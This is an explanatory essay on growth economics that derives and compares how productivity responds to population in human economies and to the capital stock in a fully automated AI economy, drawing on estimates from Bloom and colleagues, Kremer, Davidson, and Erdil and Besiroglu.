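# Increasing returns to capital under AI automation: how productivity responds to the capital stock and to population

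## What the two elasticities measure

Many economic models trace long-run growth to population, because more people find more ideas and everybody can use an idea once somebody has found it. Progress in artificial intelligence has led economists to ask whether capital, the stock of machines, buildings and equipment, could take over that role. If computers and robots did the work of people, including research, a larger stock of them might raise the productivity of the whole economy much as a larger population does. An economy can also turn its output into more capital, which it can no longer do with population.

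The population elasticity of productivity is the percentage by which productivity rises in the long run when population rises by 1%. The capital elasticity of productivity is the percentage by which productivity rises when the capital stock rises by 1%, through the extra learning and research that the capital does.

### Output, productivity and elasticity

A production function is a formula that gives an economy's output, Y, for any quantities of its inputs. The usual inputs are capital, K, and labor, L. A common version is

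Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

and Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review by two researchers at the institute Epoch AI, use these same exponents for an economy of workers and machines. The term A is total factor productivity, or output per unit of combined inputs. If two countries have identical machines and identical workforces and one of them produces a fifth more, its A is 20% higher. Technology in the everyday sense is part of A, and so is anything else that gets more out of the same inputs, such as a better way of running a warehouse. Nobody observes A directly. Economists work it out as whatever remains of output growth once they have accounted for the growth of capital and labor.

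An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The exponents in the formula are elasticities, so 1% more capital, with everything else fixed, raises output by 0.3%. The effect compounds for larger changes. With an elasticity of 0.32, doubling one quantity multiplies the other by 2^0.32, or about 1.25, and a second doubling brings the total multiple to about 1.56.

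Economists use "productivity" for both A and output per person, which respond differently to the same cause. When A rises, output rises and the economy installs more machines for each worker, which raises output again. With the exponents above, and with capital keeping pace with output, each 1% increase in A eventually raises output per person by about 1.4% (1 divided by 0.7). An elasticity of 0.32 for A is therefore equivalent to an elasticity of about 0.46 for output per person, and a reader who confuses the two can mistake this difference for a disagreement between studies.

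### Copying factories and sharing ideas

Returns to scale describe how output changes when all inputs grow in the same proportion. If doubling every input doubles output, returns are constant. If output less than doubles, returns are decreasing, and if it more than doubles, they are increasing. The formula above has constant returns to capital and labor because its two exponents add to 1.

The usual reason for expecting constant returns is the replication argument. Jones (2019), in an essay on the work of the economist Paul Romer, illustrates it with a computer factory. To double production, a firm can build an equivalent factory across the street and fill it with equivalent workers and materials. Jones offers this only as a benchmark, and it has an obvious gap, since the firm cannot copy land or ore deposits. How much the gap matters depends on how large a part such resources play in production.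 Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of the theory (revised in 2025), put the share of natural resources in income below 5%.

Constant returns to scale are compatible with steeply diminishing returns to any one input, and a Reed College coursebook warns students against confusing the two. Diminishing returns set in when one input grows while the others stay fixed. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a summary of a longer study for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) imagines giving a billion laptops to the workers who would gain most from them. Output rises, and a second billion still helps somewhat. After ten billion, the next billion makes little difference, because each laptop needs a user and the number of people has not changed. Capital in today's economy faces diminishing returns in the same way, which is why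 investment alone cannot sustain growth in the standard models.

An idea is nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use it at once without leaving less for the rest, whereas a laptop is a rival good because only one person can type on it at a time. Jones's example of an idea is the formula for oral rehydration therapy, a cheap mixture that saves children from dying of dehydration. The formula does not become scarcer as it saves more children.

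Because designs are nonrival, a second computer factory needs its own workers and machines but can use the first one's designs. Doubling the rival inputs, workers and machines, is therefore enough to double output, and any improvement in the designs raises it further. In a 2024 interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Besiroglu applied this argument to an AI company. With twice the chips, the company could produce about twice as much text from its models. If it doubled everything, it would also have twice the research staff, who would find ways to get more out of each chip and employee, so output would more than double.

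Jones (2021) writes in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that income per person depends "on the aggregate stock of ideas, not the stock ..." because everyone can use every idea. Doubling the number of workers halves the number of laptops per worker until investment catches up, but each worker can still use all the existing ideas and, in time, those that the new workers find. Long-run growth in this theory equals the degree of increasing returns multiplied by the growth rate of research effort. The population elasticity measures that degree. It need not be large, since new ideas tend to get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and estimates of it rest on several quite different kinds of evidence.

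### How the feedback loop broke, and how AI might restore it

Increasing returns make growth speed up only if output feeds back into the inputs. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, the full study behind the laptop example, Davidson (2021) uses a term from the growth literature and calls an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Capital is accumulable in every growth model, because people invest part of what they produce. Labor has been accumulable in some periods of history but not others, and Davidson's account of the past and possible future of growth depends on that variation.

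For most of the past ten thousand years, on this account, labor was accumulable. Food limited the number of people, so a farming technique that produced more food led to a larger population, which came up with the next technique sooner. Davidson's summary illustrates this with an example in which every 100 new ideas allow the population to double. A small early population needs 3,000 years to find the first 100 ideas. After doubling, it finds the next 100 in perhaps 1,000 years, and after doubling again, it finds another 100 in 300 years.

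Around 1880, people in the richer countries began to have fewer children even as their incomes rose, a change called the demographic transition. Population kept growing, but extra output now made people richer and better educated instead of more numerous. Growth stopped accelerating, and income per person in the leading economies has risen by about 2% a year since 1900. Davidson explains this roughly constant progress by exponential growth in the number of researchers, which offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

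If AI systems can do what workers and researchers do, output can buy more of them, and labor can be accumulated again in the form of machines. More ideas then raise output, more output buys more AI systems, and more AI systems produce more ideas. Davidson says this requires systems that can replace people across a very wide range of tasks, from laboratory science to starting businesses and upgrading factories. If an essential task still needs a person, the supply of people may again limit growth.

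Davidson's best evidence for the historical half of this story comes from a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that had no contact with one another from about 10,000 BCE: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matches their ranking by initial population. Two unrelated rankings of five items would match only once in 120 tries. Still, this evidence is limited because five regions is a small sample, and a continent differs from a small island in many ways besides population.

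However, Davidson concedes that most papers on very long-run growth describe a single jump around the industrial revolution instead of a gradual acceleration. In one such theory, growth jumps once technology is good enough for firms to switch to methods that need little land. The ancient data are too poor to settle the matter, and growth may have been flat from 5000 BCE to 1500. David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, fitted a model of the feedback loop to the whole record and found that growth around the industrial revolution was faster than the model predicted. It is also possible that ideas became much harder to find in the twentieth century, and that acceleration would have ended even if people had kept having large families. Davidson thought this unlikely, because in several models a population that kept growing as output grew would have overcome the diminishing returns that economists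 have measured.

Davidson also took models that economists built to explain growth since 1900 and changed a single assumption, letting capital substitute far more effectively for labor. With plausible parameters, these models often give explosive growth too, so the case for AI does not depend entirely on ancient history. They have a different weakness, which is that they describe a century in which labor could not be accumulated. Their good fit to that century therefore does not show how well they would perform once labor can be accumulated.

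### The two effects of more capital

An economy in which AI does all the work has a simpler production function, because labor drops out of it. Erdil and Besiroglu write it as

Y = A × K^β

where K now includes the computers and robots that have taken over from people. In this economy an increase in K raises output in two ways, and much confusion comes from counting them as one.

More machines produce more goods. The exponent β (beta) measures this direct effect as the elasticity of output to everything that investment can increase, with A held fixed. The replication argument suggests a β of 1, since copying every machine in a fully automated economy copies the whole economy. Scarce land would make β somewhat lower.

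The other effect works through A. Some of the new machines do research or improve methods during ordinary production, and their findings raise the output of every machine, including the old ones. The capital elasticity of productivity measures only this effect. Suppose, for illustration, that β is 1 and the capital elasticity is 0.32. Doubling the capital stock then doubles output because there are twice as many machines. Once the new research has taken effect, A is also higher by a factor of 1.25, so output is 2.5 times its original level.

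In the standard model of a human economy, both effects of capital are weak. The exponent on capital is only about 0.3, and if people do all the research, additional machines don't directly raise A. Automating production raises the exponent, and automating research raises the capital elasticity of productivity above zero. Trammell and Korinek consider these two changes separately in their survey. They find that full automation of production would greatly raise the growth rate under almost any standard assumptions. Automating research alone might not, because constraints on the research process could keep growth bounded.

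The capital elasticity in an automated economy may equal the population elasticity in a human one, with machines in the place of people. This is true only if doubling the machines adds as much to what the economy learns as doubling the people would, and the replication argument does not establish that.

### Exponential, hyperbolic and explosive growth

The distinction between the two effects also matters for the shape of growth. When machines build more machines, Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If A is fixed, the stock grows by the same percentage every year. This exponential growth can be fast, but each doubling takes as long as the one before. *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay on self-replicating robots, likewise concludes that the robot population grows at a constant rate as long as robot technology stays constant and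 resources do not run short.

If A rises as well, the growth rate rises. Trammell and Korinek describe robots that double their numbers in one year and triple them in the next. Growth is hyperbolic when its rate increases with the size of the economy, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. If an economy's first doubling took 20 years, the next 10, the next 5, and so on, it would double infinitely many times within 40 years, which no real economy could do. Critics have objected to the models for this reason. Davidson replies that any model applies only within limits and may still be informative before the economy reaches them.

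Explosive growth is defined by how fast output grows, not by the shape of the growth curve. Davidson defines it as growth of 30% a year in gross world product (the output of the whole world), about ten times the recent rate. World output would double every two to three years instead of every 20 to 30. The electrification of Britain and the United States, which took about 70 years, would take seven. To rule out rebounds from disaster, Erdil and Besiroglu also require output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year.

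Hyperbolic growth can be slow. World growth, for example, took thousands of years to climb from 0.03% to 0.3% a year. Growth can also be explosive at a constant rate. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, infers from standard data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

This bears on a complaint in *The limits to explosive growth*, a sceptical essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. If the elasticity of output to capital is even slightly below 1, diminishing returns eventually make growth settle down; if it is slightly above 1, output accelerates towards infinity. The essay treats the forecasts of Davidson and of Erdil and Besiroglu as a trivial consequence of this threshold. That is correct about the very long run, but over a few decades an economy just below the threshold and one just above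 it behave much alike. Trammell and Korinek work through a case in which land is in fixed supply and receives 5% of income. Growth never becomes hyperbolic in this case, but automation still raises the steady growth rate more than tenfold.

A stronger reason for caution is that automation may arrive piecemeal. In a model that Jones and Tonetti calibrated to the history of US industries, automating both goods and ideas makes growth accelerate, but remarkably slowly, because the tasks that improve least hold back the output of all the others.

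## Estimating how productivity responds to population

Published figures imply population elasticities of A ranging from 0.3 to 2. Doubling the population would eventually raise A by about a quarter at the low end and quadruple it at the high end. Much of this gap comes from the choice of denominator, which is easier to see with a formula for the elasticity.

### Deriving the elasticity

The usual starting point, which Erdil and Besiroglu share with most of this literature, is an equation for the progress of research:

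growth rate of A = c × A^(−φ) × R^λ

Here R is research input, such as the number of researchers, and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster A grows when more people do research at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers makes A grow twice as fast. Kuruc (2024), in *Population Growth, Ideas and the Speed of History*, explains that λ could be below 1 because people who work at the same time may solve the same problem twice, or above 1 because they can help one another. The exponent φ (phi) measures how much harder each further percentage gain becomes as A rises. Several of the papers below write β for this exponent or use φ to mean 1 minus this exponent.

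Suppose two worlds grow at the same steady rate g, and one has twice as many researchers as the other. Setting the growth rate equal to g and solving for A gives

A = (c/g)^(1/φ) × R^(λ/φ)

If the same fraction of people do research in both worlds, R is proportional to population, N. A is then proportional to N^r, where r = λ/φ. The larger world keeps a higher A, but it does not grow faster forever, because a higher A makes further gains harder. With r = 0.32, the most widely used value, doubling the population raises A by about 25%.

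Capital then adds to the effect on income. Take the production function Y = A × K^α × N^(1−α), counting everybody as a worker for simplicity, and let capital stay at a fixed multiple k of output. Substituting kY for K and dividing by N gives

Y/N = k^(α/(1−α)) × A^(1/(1−α))

The elasticity of output per person with respect to population is therefore r/(1−α). For α = 0.3 this is 0.32/0.7, or about 0.46, so doubling the population raises output per person by about 37% and total output to about 2.75 times its old level.

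*From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) derives a more general formula, in which the elasticity of total output to population is the exponent on labor plus r times the exponent on A, all divided by 1 minus the exponent on capital. With the numbers above, the elasticity is 1.46 for total output and 0.46 for output per person. If 5% of income goes to land instead of labor, the elasticity per person drops to 0.39, and doubling the population raises output per person by 31%. The saving rate does not enter the formula, so a country that saves more is richer but gains the same percentage from a larger population.

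All of these long-run gains arrive slowly. Kuruc shows that when λ is 1 and researchers are a constant share of the population, A depends only on the total person-years lived so far. A world with twice as many people therefore reaches the same level of A in half the time. Kuruc concludes that a larger population need not improve anybody's life, because it makes both people and ideas arrive earlier. If the population was already growing by 1% a year, a sudden doubling would raise A by about 11% after 50 years, 17% after 100, and 25% in the long run.

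The equation becomes less trustworthy when research input rises very suddenly, a point the economist Phil Trammell made on the Epoch AI podcast. Adding engineers to an assembly line speeds up its improvement, but there is a limit to what any number of them can achieve in five minutes. The equation has no such limit when λ is constant.

### Research effort since the 1930s

The figure of 0.32 comes from American data. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) compares the growth of A in the United States with the research effort behind it. The paper measures effort as investment in research, software and other intellectual products, divided by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, which gives the number of "effective researchers" the money could have hired. This number had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or about 4.3% a year, while the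 growth of A had slowed somewhat, so growth per effective researcher had fallen by a factor of 41.

Research productivity fell by about 5% a year while A grew by about 1.5% a year, so each 1% rise in A went with a fall of about 3.4% in research productivity. If λ is 1, φ is 3.4 and r is 0.29. Bloom, Jones and colleagues later published the study in the *American Economic Review* (2020). *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) reports an estimate from the published version that is equivalent to a φ of 3.1, which gives the familiar r of 0.32.

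Estimating r does not require knowing λ. When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research input. With the working paper's figures, this ratio is 1.5/4.3, or 0.35. It differs from 0.29 because the growth of A was not quite steady.

The elasticity of A depends on which kind of productivity the 0.32 describes. In some models, ideas make each worker more effective instead of multiplying all inputs. This labor-augmenting productivity rises one for one with income per person in the long run, so it already includes the response of capital. If the 0.32 were of this kind, the elasticity of A would be only 0.22, and doubling the population would raise A by 17%.

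The working paper shows that the elasticity of 0.32 applies to A. For the years since 1950, Bloom and colleagues used the Bureau of Labor Statistics series for multifactor productivity (another name for total factor productivity) and added back the contribution of research. Erdil and Besiroglu also give 0.32 as a figure for total factor productivity. It can therefore be divided by 0.7 to obtain the effect on income per person. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, where the basic model contains no capital, Jones applies an elasticity of one third directly to living standards instead of dividing by 0.7, so population growth of 1% a year eventually yields income growth of 0.3% a year. If that third is an elasticity of A, including capital would raise income growth to nearly 0.5% a year.

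The 0.32 for research effort applies to population only if a larger population would put the same share of its people into research. The US population less than tripled while research effort rose 23-fold, so most of the increase in research came from devoting a larger share of the economy to it. In Jones's accounting, population growth explains only about 20% of American growth since 1950. Rising education, better allocation of resources and more intensive research explain the rest, and none of these can increase forever.

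The estimate also counts only American research spending, although American firms use foreign ideas too. Jones warns against applying the theory to single countries for this reason, since places like Luxembourg and Singapore don't grow only because of ideas that their own researchers invented. If research grew faster in the rest of the world than in the United States, the true r is below 0.32, and if it grew more slowly, r is higher. Some of the growth in A may also have come from moving people and capital to better uses, in which case ideas contributed less and r is again lower. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge both problems, but they doubt that any reasonable correction would overturn the finding that research productivity has fallen sharply.

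They made the same calculation for individual technologies and for publicly traded companies. The last column below is 1/φ, assuming λ = 1.

| Scope | φ | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930–2015 | 3.4 | 0.29 |
| Density of computer chips, 1971–2014 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.14 to 0.22 |
| Soybean yields, 1969–2009 | 3.8 to 6.3 | 0.16 to 0.26 |
| Wheat yields, 1969–2009 | 3.7 to 6.8 | 0.15 to 0.27 |
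| Listed companies, over three decades | 0.9 to 1.8 | 0.56 to 1.1 |

Doubling chip density takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, a well-known example of declining research productivity. But density grew by 35% a year throughout, so the decline per unit of progress was small. Cotton research became more productive over time on one of two measures. Because these trends vary so much between fields, the aggregate figure must depend on what a society chooses to research, and there is no strong reason to expect it to always be 0.32.

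### Harder ideas or wasted research

In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues object that measured research productivity depends on what counts as one idea. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage. On this definition, research on chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, the same research became about 64,000 times more productive.

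This is a fair complaint about the study's title and about how its results are popularly discussed, but it doesn't affect r, which depends on the growth rates of A and research input. Measuring ideas in a different unit changes neither rate. Guzey and colleagues also consider total factor productivity a terrible measure of innovation, which is a more serious objection here. If statisticians overlook many improvements in the quality of goods, for example, A has grown faster than the official series and r is higher than 0.32.

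Researchers also dispute why research productivity fell. Almeida and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Klüppel and Knott measured research productivity more directly and found no depletion of ideas. Existing knowledge made new knowledge slightly easier to produce, with an exponent between 1.02 and 1.24, which corresponds to a φ just below zero. Taken literally, this implies that there is no finite long-run elasticity, because growth would accelerate even with a constant number of researchers. Growth in the rich countries has not accelerated over the past century. Klüppel and Knott agree that aggregate research productivity has declined, but they suspect this is because companies have become worse at organizing research and too much of it now takes place in universities.

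Trammell mentions a similar claim by James Bessen and a co-author, who argue that new research increasingly displaces earlier research. Trammell gives the example of a company that spends billions on logistics to take customers from a rival that would have served them almost as well, which makes the company very rich but benefits society very little. If a growing share of research spending goes into such races for the same customers, comparing that spending with productivity will make it look as if ideas have become harder to find. Trammell is unsure whether this argument is entirely right.

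If it is right, the effect on r could be large. If half of the growth in research effort since the 1930s went into such races, useful research grew by about 2.2% a year instead of 4.3%, and the ratio of growth rates rises from 0.35 to 0.7. Whether the higher figure applies to population depends on what causes the waste. If the cause is patent law or business fashion, a larger population might not increase the waste, and 0.7 is the better estimate. If the number of rivals chasing each market rises with the number of people, a larger population would waste more research too, and the lower figure already includes this effect.

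Research may also spread across more products as an economy grows, leaving the effort per product unchanged. Almeida and colleagues report that Ang and Madsen, using data on 26 countries from 1870 to 2010, concluded that growth in product variety had cancelled out the research that came with population growth. In models with this feature, the growth rate of income does not depend on population growth. Kuruc notes, however, that Jones showed in 1999 that a larger population still raises income per person in these models. This matters here because r concerns the level of productivity.

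Other ways of choosing the exponents give higher values of r. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) draws on a survey of existing estimates and uses an exponent of 1/2 on existing ideas (φ in the notation used here) and 2/5 on research labor (λ). These values make r 0.8 even before counting the equipment researchers use. This is a calibration for a model and deserves less weight than a measured ratio of growth rates, but it gives some idea of the range of values the literature allows.

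### A million years of population growth

Nobody recorded research spending for most of history, so the evidence consists of population estimates. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a model of the feedback loop between population and technology that can be tested with these estimates. He assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something regardless of population size, so technology improves at a rate proportional to population. Population grows in step with technology, so its growth rate should also be proportional to its size.

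The data fit this prediction well until the middle of the twentieth century. Across 37 periods between one million BCE and 1990, population growth was about 0.52 percentage points a year faster for each additional billion people. Population alone accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. The coefficient was almost the same, 0.54, when Kremer dropped the estimates for years before 200 BCE, which rest on archaeology. It roughly doubled in a smaller sample of 11 evenly spaced periods, so its exact size is not reliable. Kremer also notes that three engineers fitted a similar equation in 1960 and predicted, presumably as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026.

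Population and its growth rate both rose over time, but technology could have driven both if it accelerated by itself, with each invention making the next one easier. Kremer replies that this would require existing technology to have a very strong effect on new technology. To match the historical record without any effect from population, a doubling of the level of technology, A, would have to make A grow eight times as fast. A roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, and its growth did not speed up by anything close to that much.

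In the notation used here, Kremer's data imply that λ minus the product of φ and land's share of income is about 1. Many pairs of λ and φ satisfy this, so the data alone do not determine r. To choose one pair, Kremer assumes that A grows by 2% a year in the modern leading economies while their population grows by 1%. With a land share of one third, λ is then 1.2 and φ is 0.6, which makes r equal to 2.

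An elasticity of 2 is the high figure in the literature. It is the ratio of two modern growth rates, and it attributes all technical progress to population growth. Bloom and colleagues instead divide by the growth of research effort, which was about four times as fast as the population growth Kremer assumes, and they use a somewhat lower growth rate for A. An elasticity of 2 would be correct if research had kept a constant share of the economy. Because that share rose greatly, Bloom and colleagues' lower figure is much better supported for the modern period.

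The modern estimate of r, 0.32, is compatible with the ancient acceleration in population growth, though the ancient record offers little independent support for that exact number. In Kremer's model, population growth speeds up only if r exceeds land's share of income. Kremer calls one third a generous estimate of that share in an economy of land and labor, and 0.32 falls just short of it. But Kremer also considers a version with capital in which land receives only a tenth of income, which 0.32 easily exceeds.

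In Kremer's simple model, ideas do not get harder to find, whereas Bloom and colleagues find that research input has to grow about three times as fast as productivity. Trammell once took this contrast to suggest that the difficulty of finding ideas was itself increasing and might eventually halt progress. Trammell now thinks the comparison fails because the two studies measure different things. Ancient growth meant more human bodies, which are copies of the same object, while modern growth consists mainly of new and better goods for each person. Modern inventors also work for profit, and they may invest less if they expect to be displaced soon, even when good ideas are plentiful. The objection seems right, and it makes it harder to say which estimate suits an economy in which machines build copies of themselves.

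Recent work on the Industrial Revolution raises a further doubt about estimating r from historical data. The essay *Explosive growth from substitution* summarizes a 2025 paper in which Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson fitted a flexible growth model to centuries of British data. Population, wages and capital all grew quickly from 1750 onward. Land rents stayed nearly flat, though they should have soared if the economy still depended on land. The essay infers that land had become less important, most plausibly because coal and steam power replaced energy from fields and forests. It credits much of the takeoff to this substitution.

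Growth can speed up in this way without any change in r. In Kremer's model, a given r produces more acceleration as land's share of income falls, so inferring r from the speed of the British takeoff while holding that share fixed overestimates r. Population may still have mattered, because people had to invent the steam engine. The British data show how the steam engine raised output, but they cannot show how many people it took to invent it.

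In a good natural experiment, only the number of people would change, and researchers would then track technology. Single countries cannot provide such an experiment as long as ideas cross borders. Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but was richer because it could make better use of technology from elsewhere. More people on the same land may also be poorer, and poverty may hold back research. Kremer calculates that population growth would reduce total research in this way only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income, or faster than the seventh power in a version of the model that includes capital.

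Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, use differences between countries that arose independently of their economies to test whether better technology in preindustrial times produced larger populations instead of richer ones. Kremer's model also relies on this effect of technology on population, but it can't be used to estimate r. For the effect of population on technology, Kremer's comparison of five isolated regions is still the closest thing to an experiment, but it provides only a ranking, not an elasticity.

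### Cities, trade and unused specialization

More people can also raise productivity without doing any research, because they can specialize. Trammell notes that everybody in a town of 100 people has to make do with a generic barber and a generic restaurant, while a city has room for many kinds of each. Economists tend to think that these benefits are substantial as a population grows to the size of a small city or a small country, but slight beyond that.

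One reason is that similar countries seem to gain little from trading with each other. If size brought large benefits, joining two markets would bring them too, yet Trammell puts the gains from trade between the United States and Canada at perhaps a few percent of output. If doubling the size of a market raised output per person by 3%, the elasticity would be about 0.04, less than a tenth of the 0.46 derived above. The two figures are compatible because American and Canadian companies would use many of the same ideas even if they never traded, so the gains from trade leave out most of what a larger population contributes through research. In theory the two effects are closely related, and Jones's slides for *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* place well-known trade models, such as Krugman's from 1979 and Eaton and Kortum's from 2002, in the same family as the research models.

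People in large cities are visibly more productive, but some of this difference may be a statistical artifact. *Artificial Increasing Returns to Scale and the Problem of Sampling from Lognormals* (2018) shows how productivity can appear to rise with city size even if people gain nothing from one another's presence and talented people do not sort themselves into large cities. Individual productivity is very unequal, and a few exceptional people account for much of the total. A large city is likely to have some of them, but a small town will usually have none, so its average usually falls below that of the whole population. Plotting output against city size will then show increasing returns that come entirely from chance. City life may also have real benefits, but a raw comparison of cities cannot serve as an estimate of r.

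Trammell suspects that the benefits of specialization are larger than current estimates. The gains are large for a village and a town, and on this view it would be a strange coincidence if they stopped at about the size of a small city in 2025. It is more likely that they appear to stop there because people need time to invent the specialties that a larger population makes possible. Medieval universities had only a few kinds of scholar. If many more scholars had suddenly arrived, most would have duplicated one another's work until somebody developed fields such as molecular biology. World population and cities grew so fast over the last century that much of the specialization they make possible may not have happened yet, in which case it would continue even if population stopped growing.

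If so, studies of trade and cities measure only the gains people have so far realized from larger populations, and they understate the long-run elasticity. Trammell calls this a pet theory and does not estimate the missing gains. The theory is also hard to test with existing data, because a gain that arrives generations after the population growth that made it possible will look like ordinary technical progress.

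## Deriving the response to capital when AI replaces labor

Estimates of the population elasticity describe human researchers. To apply them to an automated economy, one needs a model of how machines take over the research. Erdil and Besiroglu use a very simple one, in which capital makes all goods, so that Y = A × K^β, and A still follows the research equation of the human economy:

growth rate of A = c × A^(−φ) × R^λ

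The only change is that research input, R, now consists of machines.

### Research by machines

Suppose a fixed fraction f of the capital stock does research, so that R = fK. At a steady growth rate, A is proportional to R^(λ/φ), as in the derivation for population, and therefore to K^r, where r is again λ/φ. With r = 0.32, doubling the capital stock eventually raises A by about 25%.

The result also holds without steady growth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) integrates the same equation over time for research on AI and finds that A^φ rises linearly with accumulated research effort. An economy that has always had twice as much capital has 2^λ times as much accumulated effort, so its A is 2^(λ/φ) times as high once the starting level of A no longer matters.

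Replacing A with K^r in the production function makes output proportional to K^(β+r), where β is the direct effect of more machines and r is their effect through research. Returns to capital are increasing if β + r is above 1.

This threshold matters because machines wear out, and an economy that invests a fixed share of its output can maintain capital only in proportion to that output. Suppose a windfall doubles the capital stock where β + r is 0.62. Once research has caught up, output is 1.54 times what it would have been without the windfall, which is enough to maintain only 1.54 times the capital. As capital shrinks to that level, output falls to 1.31 times what it would have been, then to 1.18 times, and the effect of the windfall fades. Where β + r is 1.32, doubling capital raises output 2.5-fold. That is enough to maintain 2.5 times the capital, which raises output to 3.3 times what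 it would have been, and output keeps pulling further ahead.

The same condition follows from growth rates. When capital and output grow together at a constant rate, the production function requires A to grow 1 − β times as fast as capital. In the research equation, A grows r times as fast as capital. If r is greater than 1 − β, A grows faster than constant growth requires, so the growth of capital and output speeds up. Erdil and Besiroglu prove this for an economy that spends a constant share of its output on research. Growth in their model is hyperbolic if r + β exceeds 1 and can be exponential only if r + β is exactly 1.

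### Before and after automation

In today's economy the direct effect of capital is about 0.3. Adding 0.32 gives 0.62, so growth does not accelerate. Even 0.62 is too high, because it assumes that machines already do all the research. The table below separates automating production from automating research and leaves out scarce land.

| Who makes goods | Who does research | β | Effect through A | Sum | Output after doubling capital |
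|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and machines | People | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | × 1.2 |
| People and machines | Machines | 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.62 | × 1.5 |
| Machines | People | 1 | 0 | 1 | × 2 |
| Machines | Machines | 1 | 0.32 | 1.32 | × 2.5 |

Most of the change comes from production, which adds 0.7 to the sum, while research adds 0.32. Trammell and Korinek point out that once β is 1, any positive response of A to capital, however small, makes growth hyperbolic. The exact value of r then affects only how strongly growth accelerates.

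The value of r matters more if β is below 1. With r = 0.32, returns are increasing as long as β is above 0.68. Doubling every machine would then need to raise output by only 60% with A fixed, not the 100% the replication argument implies. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore think the case for increasing returns holds even if the replication argument is wrong by a wide margin. If land received 5% of income, for instance, β would be 0.95 and β + r would be 1.27. The threshold for β is 1 − r, so if the true r is 0.22, β has to exceed 0.78.

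The threshold also depends on the assumption that ideas multiply the output of every machine. Erdil and Besiroglu first try a more general proof that also covers economies where ideas and machines are useful only in fixed proportions. Acceleration is guaranteed in those economies only if r is above one half, and the estimate of 0.32 is too low. They then exclude such economies, because A is a simple multiplier in the model that Bloom and colleagues used to estimate r. In that model, more machines are useful even while ideas lag behind. The multiplier assumption is standard, but the result depends heavily on it, and the estimate of r does not test it.

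### Comparing capital with people

In this model, a 1% increase in capital in an automated economy eventually raises A by 0.32%, the same amount as a 1% increase in population does in a human economy.

The figures for output are harder to compare. Doubling the population of a human economy eventually multiplies output by 2.75, and doubling capital in the automated economy multiplies it by 2.5, but only the 2.75 includes the investment that follows. If a human economy doubles its people and machines together, output rises by a factor of 2 from the extra inputs and 1.25 from the higher A, or 2.5 in all. Output has then grown more than the capital stock, so further investment follows and brings the total to 2.75. Output stops rising there because the additional machines have no additional people to work with. In the automated economy, output has also grown more than capital, but a shortage of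 workers doesn't limit the investment that follows.

Automation therefore need not make research any more responsive to its inputs, but it does let the economy buy those inputs. Using a rough estimate of how much computation a brain performs, Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips has doubled about every ten months for six years, whereas American research effort, growing at 4.3% a year, took about 16 years to double. Spending on information-processing equipment is still below 2% of American output, so it has room to grow.

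Machines might also have a different r from people. Trammell and Korinek cite Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who argue that the average ability of researchers fell as a larger share of the population went into research. If so, research effort grew less than measured, and correcting for this raises r to about 0.6. An AI company can run more copies of its best system without lowering average ability. If r is 0.6 for machines, doubling capital triples output.

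λ could be higher for machines as well. Human brains exchange information slowly, so a large team wastes effort that a single large mind might not. In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell suggested that AI could grow by becoming larger and better integrated as well as more numerous, in which case a λ taken from human teams is too pessimistic. φ could be lower, since ideas may have become harder to find partly because a human brain cannot consider large combinations of existing ideas at once. These arguments are plausible, but only the one about ability comes with a number, and that number is based on human researchers.

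Even for human research, the estimate of r depends heavily on the choice of evidence. In an appendix on the limits of historical growth, Erdil and Besiroglu use values from two meta-analyses of research on innovation instead of Bloom and colleagues' figures. Those values put λ and φ both at 0.2, which makes r equal to 1. Doubling capital in an automated economy would then quadruple output.

### When research grows with output

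The exponent also depends on how research input is defined. It could be a fixed fraction of the machines or a fixed fraction of output. Output is a natural choice if better technology makes every machine a better researcher. Trammell and Korinek offer another reason to use output, which is that research may need information that only economic activity generates, such as experience with products in use. The supply of useful research would then grow with output, even if computers could run any number of brilliant virtual scientists.

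Let R = fY, with β = 1. Since Y is A × K, the research equation becomes

growth rate of A = c × f^λ × A^(λ−φ) × K^λ

and the long-run elasticity of A to capital is λ/(φ − λ). With λ = 1 and φ = 3.1, this is 1/2.1, or about 0.48. Doubling capital raises A by 39% instead of 25%, and multiplies output by about 2.8. The effect is larger because each improvement in A also increases the research budget, which leads to further improvements.

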